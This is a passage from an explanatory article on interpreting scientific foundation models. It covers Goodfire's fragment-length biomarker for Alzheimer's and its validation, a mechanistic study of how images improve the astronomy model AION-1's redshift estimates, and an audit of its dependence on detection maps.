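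Goodfire next tested the idea without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates, far too many for 81 people. Goodfire therefore repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 measures selected at least 90 times. It then combined them into one score with logistic regression, a standard statistical model.

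The test group was 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA. Goodfire followed the same procedure with simple measures of methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Information used | AUC (also called AUROC) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
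| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUC of 0.78 means that a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy person 78% of the time. The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the signal is probably not pure chance. But the interval includes AUCs from barely useful to excellent. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the test gives only weak evidence that length works better than methylation.

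The independent test group is the strongest part of the study. Because the simple classifier uses neither Pleiades nor the SAE, its result doesn't depend on whether the nine features are stable or correctly labelled. Goodfire used the features only to help choose what to measure, and a poor choice would most likely have failed on the new people. A researcher who knew the cancer studies could have tried fragment length without any model, and Goodfire says those studies also influenced its choice of measures. It calls the contribution "hypothesis triage", a way of deciding which ideas to test first.

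The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's is better described as a promising hypothesis than as an established finding, because the test group had 25 people. Goodfire calls fragment length a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's, arguing that nobody had applied it systematically to the disease. Its *Life Sciences* page describes the result as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

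### What clinical confirmation would need

Researchers first need to test the 11 measures on more people. With 500 participants, half of them patients, an AUC of 0.78 would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.82. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way. For a fair test, researchers would have to fix the measures, their weights and the cut-off for a positive result before seeing the new data.

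Researchers would also have to rule out differences in how clinics handle blood. If patients' samples were stored longer than other people's, for example, the fragments could differ in length for reasons unrelated to the disease. Goodfire tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of using absolute values, but it acknowledges that length may still reflect something other than the disease. A stronger safeguard would be to collect and process every sample in the same way, without telling the laboratory who is ill.

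A useful test must distinguish Alzheimer's from other causes of memory loss, not just from good health. Goodfire applied its final classifier to a Parkinson's dataset and got an AUC of 0.51, no better than chance. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that works poorly on samples from another source would give the same result. Testing people with Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and other forms of dementia in one study would distinguish between these explanations.

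Doctors would then need to know whether fragment length adds anything to existing protein blood tests, and whether it detects Alzheimer's early enough to affect treatment. Laboratory experiments would have to establish why the lengths differ. Several of the 11 measures count fragments shorter than the 147 letters of DNA around a nucleosome, which suggests that DNA packaging may break down differently in people with Alzheimer's, though Goodfire has not tested this mechanism.

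## Why do images help an astronomy model estimate distances to galaxies?

AION-1, an astronomy foundation model, estimates galaxies' distances better when it receives images as well as brightness measurements. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. Like the Alzheimer's study, it starts with a model that makes useful predictions and looks for the signal behind them.

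### Redshift and photometry

The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels. A galaxy's redshift, z, is the fraction by which its light has stretched. If light leaves a galaxy with a wavelength of 400 nanometres and reaches us at 480, z is 80/400 = 0.2. More distant galaxies generally have higher redshifts, so astronomers use redshift as a stand-in for distance.

A spectrum gives the redshift very precisely, because it contains narrow lines whose original wavelengths astronomers know. But spectra take a lot of telescope time. Moran, Andrews and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Learning Improves Photometric Redshifts in All Regions of Color Space* that current telescopes can't collect spectra for any significant fraction of the galaxies that new surveys will photograph.

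Surveys therefore rely on photometry, which measures a galaxy's total brightness through a few coloured filters. Many galaxies are much fainter at wavelengths below about 400 nanometres. As redshift increases, this drop in brightness moves from the green filter towards the red one, which changes the galaxy's colour. But dust inside a galaxy also reddens its light, so colour is an ambiguous clue to redshift.

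Astronomers can estimate redshifts from galaxies' colours by comparing the colours with a library of model spectra, or by training a predictor on galaxies with measured spectra. Trained predictors can be more precise, but *The Spectral Energy Distributions of Galaxies* (2025) warns that they depend on how well the training galaxies represent the galaxies astronomers want to study.

### What the images add

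Zhang and colleagues used the smallest version of AION-1, which has 300 million parameters. They froze its encoder and trained two small networks, called readouts, to predict redshift from the encoder's output. One readout used only photometry, which consisted of nine numbers per galaxy: brightness in four optical and four infrared bands, and the amount of Milky Way dust in front of the galaxy. The other also used an image, which AION-1 converts into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 tokens. They trained the readouts on 54,204 galaxies and tested them on 13,551, all with redshifts measured from spectra.

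They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average redshift)

Photometry alone scored 0.869, and adding images raised the score to 0.931, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The images cut the squared error almost in half, from 13.1% of the total variation to 6.9%.

How much images help depends on the photometry available. In Parker and colleagues' own tests of the same model, photometry covered only the four optical bands and scored 0.75. Images raised the score to 0.93, a gain about three times as large as the other team's. The two teams used different samples, but the other team's richer photometry probably explains much of the difference.

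Moran and colleagues had already compared the outputs of photometry-based and image-based predictors. They sorted about 500,000 galaxies into 120 groups by colour and plotted predicted against true redshift within each group. Perfect predictions would lie on a line at 45°. The average angle was 41° for an image-based neural network but only 29° for a photometry-based method. The photometry-based predictions were too close to each group's average, an error known as attenuation bias.

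Moran and colleagues suggest that images help because a network can give more weight to the most informative pixels, whereas photometry adds up a galaxy's light in fixed proportions. The old, red centre of a spiral galaxy, for example, may be a better guide to redshift than its outskirts. This explanation is plausible, but comparing outputs can't confirm it, and they acknowledge that nobody understands how the networks use the images.

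### Which galaxies benefit

Zhang and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its error, divided by 1 + z, was below 0.05. Both readouts were correct for 12,441 of the test galaxies, and for another 757, only the one with images was correct. These 757 tended to contain more dust and to be fainter within the small circle at the galaxy's centre where an optical fibre collects light for the spectrum. A galaxy can be faint there because it is faint overall or because much of its light falls outside the circle.

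The next table splits the test galaxies at the median of each property. For each half, it shows how much the share of correct predictions rises, in percentage points, when AION-1 also receives an image.

| | Less dust | More dust |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter within the circle | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Fainter within the circle | 4.7 | 7.8 |

Compared with the top-left cell, more dust adds 2.9 points to the gain and a fainter centre adds 2.5. Together they add 5.6, close to the sum of 5.4, so they seem to be separate reasons for the gain. An astronomer can use this breakdown, but not an overall R², to decide which galaxies most need an image. The breakdown doesn't show how images help, since they could help with dusty galaxies even if AION-1 never estimates their dust.

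### The first of twelve blocks

AION-1's encoder has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes for redshift at every stage, with and without the image. The image improved the probe's R² by 0.02 before the first block, by 0.07 after it and by 0.09 at the end, so most of the gain appeared in the first block.

They tested this with activation patching. First they gave every galaxy another galaxy's image and left its photometry unchanged. R² fell to −0.13, worse than always guessing the average, so AION-1 doesn't fall back on the photometry when the image contradicts it. They then swapped a single block's contribution to the running activations between the normal run and this corrupted one.

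| Run | R² |
|---|---|
| Correct images | 0.931 |
| Wrong images | −0.13 |
| Wrong images, with block 1's contribution from the correct run | 0.931 |
| Correct images, with block 1's contribution from the wrong run | −0.11 |

No other block could restore or destroy the predictions in this way. Still, the later blocks matter more than they appear to in the table. Taking only block 2's contribution from the wrong run lowered R² to 0.892. That drop is small compared with a fall of more than 1, but it equals 62% of the 0.06 that images add. Block 1 also comes first, so an error there passes through all the others. The patching results are therefore better evidence of where image information enters the calculation than of where the calculation is complete.

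### Spatial extent

A galaxy's apparent size is a clue to its distance, because the same galaxy looks smaller from farther away. To test whether AION-1 uses this clue, Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with either a small round dot or a heavily blurred copy. They kept the brightness in each filter the same, so only the distribution of the light changed.

They measured how extended each galaxy is by comparing the light inside the fibre's circle with the total:

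Δm = −2.5 log₁₀(light inside the circle / total light)

Δm is 1.5 when a quarter of the light falls inside, and it is higher for more extended galaxies. The table gives R² for all test galaxies and for the fifths with the lowest and highest Δm.

| Image | All galaxies | Most compact fifth | Most extended fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.934 |
| Small dot | 0.556 | 0.671 | 0.309 |
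| Blurred copy | 0.766 | 0.540 | 0.793 |
| No image | 0.869 | 0.815 | 0.835 |

The dot worsened AION-1's predictions most for extended galaxies, and the blur worsened them most for compact ones. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on spatial extent, because if the altered images had done harm only by being unfamiliar, the harm should have been similar in every group.

The information about distance probably comes from the arrangement of the image tokens rather than from any one of them. Kendiukhov found that the 40 codes AION-1 assigns to 93% of the patches containing part of a galaxy differ almost only in brightness. A single token therefore contains little information about a galaxy's shape.

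Each block of AION-1 uses twelve parallel attention heads to combine the tokens. Each head has its own attention weights and outputs 64 numbers per token. In block 1, Head 1 appeared to be the one that measures spatial extent. A linear probe on its output predicted Δm with an R² of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next-best head. Tokens in the galaxy attended most strongly to the galaxy's bright parts, and the main pattern in the head's output varied with distance from the centre of the image.

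Yet setting Head 1's output to zero lowered the R² for redshift by only about 0.0005. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the head's output for one galaxy with its output for another at nearly the same redshift but with a very different extent. This changed the predicted redshift by less than 0.001 on average.

This is because the other heads have the information too. A probe on the remaining eleven heads together predicted Δm with an R² of 0.771, about as well as a probe on Head 1 alone, and a probe on all twelve reached 0.891. Using only probes would have led someone to pick the wrong component, and they might have concluded that AION-1 ignores extent if they had only ablated Head 1.

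Zhang and colleagues also altered the whole output of block 1 so that no linear probe on its average over tokens could predict Δm. After the attention layer of block 2, a probe could predict it again almost as well as before (0.909, compared with 0.912). Information about Δm may have remained in single tokens or nonlinear patterns, which the erasure isn't guaranteed to remove, so later layers could have used it. The recovery was only partial, since a redshift probe at the end of the encoder fell from 0.918 to 0.865, while a control erasure lowered it only to 0.908.

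### One head and the dusty galaxies

Zhang and colleagues next ablated each of the twelve heads in block 1 and ranked them by the effect. Zeroing Head 3 lowered R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head changed it by at most 0.003. Head 3 also ranked first when they retrained the readout and when they split the galaxies differently.

They then did the reverse and left only Head 3 unchanged. They replaced the output of each of the other eleven heads with its average over 5,000 training galaxies, so those outputs no longer depended on the input galaxy. R² was 0.928, almost as high as the full model's 0.931. The table groups the results by the amount of dust in the galaxy.

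| Galaxies | Photometry only | With image | With image, Head 3 only | With image, Head 3 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least dusty fifth | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.907 |
| Second | 0.914 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Third | 0.874 | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.894 |
| Fourth | 0.806 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.850 |
| Dustiest fifth | 0.774 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.754 |

Images help most in the two dustiest groups. The model keeps nearly all of that gain when Head 3 is the only active head in block 1, with the block's MLP and the eleven later blocks still active.

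Head 3 matters whether its output is replaced with zeros or with an average, but the size of the effect differs. It is harder to say exactly how much of the gain depends on the head. In the dustiest group, zeroing the output made the predictions worse than photometry alone. Using the average lowered the overall R² to 0.832, also well below the 0.869 from photometry. The readout learned its weights with Head 3 intact, so removing the head probably disrupts more than the use of the image.

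Head 3 also affects the attenuation bias that Moran and colleagues described, which is unrelated to attenuation by dust. In the dustiest fifth of galaxies, the slope of predicted against true redshift was 0.81 with photometry alone and 0.87 with images, where 1 is ideal. Without Head 3, the slope fell to 0.71, so a galaxy whose redshift is 0.10 above average would typically get a prediction about 0.07 above average. The random scatter around the line stayed slightly below its level with photometry alone, so removing Head 3 made predictions worse mostly by pulling them closer to the average.

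### What does Head 3 compute?

In Head 3, about 25% of the image tokens' attention goes to the nine photometry tokens, compared with 0.4% in Head 1. Head 3 therefore brings the two modalities together, but it is unclear what for. Zhang and colleagues tested four families of operations that an astronomer might expect it to perform.

| Possible operation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Estimating dust or another physical property of the galaxy | A linear probe for dust reaches an R² of only 0.26 on Head 3's output, compared with 0.59 at the end of the encoder. Erasing this dust information does no more harm than a control. |
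| Correcting for Milky Way dust, or following the drop in light near 400 nanometres | The output at the green-filter token doesn't vary with Milky Way dust. As redshift rises, attention doesn't move from the green filter to the red one. |
| Mapping colour or brightness across the galaxy | The main pattern in the output has an average correlation of at most 0.13 with such maps. |
| Correcting disagreements between image and photometry | Ablating Head 3 does less harm when the disagreement is larger. |

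Some of these tests are weaker than others. The galaxies had so little Milky Way dust in front of them that their corrected and uncorrected brightness were almost identical, which made a correction hard to detect. The measure of disagreement was also rough, because much of the measured disagreement came from errors in the probe that estimated brightness from the image tokens.

Another test, which assumed no particular operation, added Head 3's output to AION-1's representation of the photometry. If that output contained the extra information from the image, redshift should have become easier to predict. But adding it closed only 5% of the gap in performance between probes with and without the image, or 10% when the probe could use each token separately.

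Head 3 may mainly carry photometry to the image tokens, where later steps combine it with image information. Its output would then add little to a probe that already has the photometry, but removing the head would prevent the combination. This explanation also fits the finding that ablating the head at the image tokens did nearly all the damage, while ablating it at the photometry tokens did very little. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

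To find heads that might use Head 3's output, they screened all 144 heads in the encoder and ablated the five most promising ones outside block 1, but no ablation lowered the overall R² by more than 0.005. Cutting the connection from Head 3 to any single later head they tested reproduced at most 7% of Head 3's effect. The search didn't cover the MLPs or many weak connections acting together.

The study goes much further than a contribution score, which would show only that images help. It identifies a particular head and the galaxies for which that head matters most. But it covers one model and one task, and it doesn't yet give astronomers a new method. In the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire could measure fragment length without the model, but nobody can do the same for what Head 3 computes until they know what that is.

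### A map that overrides the pixels

Kendiukhov's audit of AION-1 examined a different input, the detection map, which Zhang and colleagues didn't supply. Parker and colleagues made the maps for training by drawing an ellipse around each object that the survey's software had found. The map therefore contains the results of an earlier analysis of the image.

The 25-pixel shift that Kendiukhov tried to repair by steering left every image pixel as it was, but changed AION-1's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%. It also changed the estimates of size, shape and redshift. Each effect was at least 110 times as large as the effect of a control edit to the galaxy's recorded position in the sky.

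The map that marks the galaxy seems to work like a switch that depends on whether there is an object at the centre. Two results count against the alternative explanation that AION-1 adds up the light inside the marked area. First, shrinking the area by 5 pixels made the estimate collapse, while enlarging it by 10 pixels barely changed the estimate. Second, in 231 images of overlapping galaxies, Kendiukhov compared a map of the central galaxy alone with one that included its neighbours. The second map enclosed much more light, but the estimate hardly changed.

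AION-1's dependence on the map appears only when the map is wrong, so an ordinary contribution score would not have revealed it. The typical error in brightness was 0.067 magnitudes (about 6%) with the image alone and 0.069 with the correct map added, so the map contributes nothing when judged by accuracy.

Conflicts involving other inputs also worsen AION-1's predictions. Kendiukhov gave the model an image with incorrect catalogue values for the galaxy's brightness in three filters and asked for the brightness in a fourth. The error rose to 0.62 magnitudes, a factor of about 1.8 in brightness. Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, pairing correct photometry with the wrong image, which also made predictions much worse than leaving the image out. AION-1 was trained on inputs that came from the same object, so little in its training would have taught it to handle conflicting ones.

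AION-1 handles missing information better than a wrong map. When Kendiukhov removed the part of a spectrum that contains a prominent hydrogen line, the model's range of likely redshifts widened, as it should. With a wrong map, the model gave a confident wrong answer. The problem was worse in the one larger version that Kendiukhov tested, where another galaxy's map changed the brightness estimate 1.6 times as much as in the smaller version.

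### The effect on cosmology

Cosmologists often sort galaxies into redshift bins and study how the galaxies in each bin are distributed. For this they need the average redshift of each bin more than the redshift of any one galaxy. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, but errors in the same direction don't. The team planning dark-energy research with the Rubin Observatory's sky survey requires

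|error in the average redshift| / (1 + z) < 0.003

At a redshift of 0.2, the average estimate must be correct to within 0.0036. Kendiukhov checked 5,000 survey images and found that in 184 of them (3.68%), the software had marked no object at the target's position. If the missing marks shifted those galaxies' estimates by 0.1 in the same direction, the average would move by about 0.0037 (0.0368 × 0.1), just over the limit.

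To estimate the real effect, Kendiukhov sorted 960 galaxies into four bins by true redshift and gave a random 3.68% of them a faulty map. Over 40 repetitions, the error in the worst bin had a median of 0.71 times the limit and exceeded the limit in 12 of them.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The faulty maps came from the 184 real failures, in which the software had still marked other objects nearby. Completely blank maps, which never occurred in the sample, would have given an error of 2.7 times the limit.
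- Every galaxy was equally likely to have a faulty map. In reality the software misses faint galaxies more often. Including this raised the median to 0.88 times the limit, a difference that could easily be chance.
- The galaxies were bright and relatively near, unlike most of those that the Rubin Observatory will photograph. The limit was also the one for studying how galaxies cluster. The one for weak lensing, which uses distortions in galaxies' shapes, is three times stricter.

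The small number of galaxies is another weakness. Each repetition had only about 35 faulty maps spread over four bins, so much of the variation between repetitions is chance. This variation would mostly disappear in a survey of millions of galaxies, and the steadier error that remained could be smaller than the median for the worst bin.

When Kendiukhov also shifted the other galaxies' maps by the offsets observed between the marked areas and the image centres, the worst bin reached 8.3 times the limit. This is an upper bound, because some of those offsets come from galaxies that really are lopsided, not from software mistakes. Adding spectra almost removed the effect of the missed detections, but most galaxies have no spectrum, which is the main reason to estimate redshifts from images.

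### Leaving out the map

AION-1 accepts any subset of its inputs, so astronomers can leave out the detection map without retraining the model. The next table shows how much this increases the typical error. The redshift errors are high because Kendiukhov used the mean of AION-1's predicted distribution, and the median works better. Only the differences between rows are therefore informative.

| Input | Brightness error (magnitudes) | Redshift error |
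|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Image and correct map | 0.069 | 0.127 |
| Image and a generic disc as the map | 0.222 | 0.157 |

Leaving out the map removed the problem and did not measurably worsen the distance estimates. Using the same centred disc for every galaxy made them much worse, so AION-1 must get more information from the map than whether an object is present.

This remedy didn't require knowing how AION-1 processes the map internally. The steering experiments don't show this, because Kendiukhov steered only in block 6 and so couldn't tell where in the network the map takes effect. The audit covers only one survey, and other surveys may miss more or fewer objects.

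Leaving out the catalogue's brightness values as a precaution would sacrifice more accuracy. Correct values halve the error in the fourth filter, from 0.067 to 0.034 magnitudes, so astronomers who want that benefit need to check the catalogue before giving it to AION-1.
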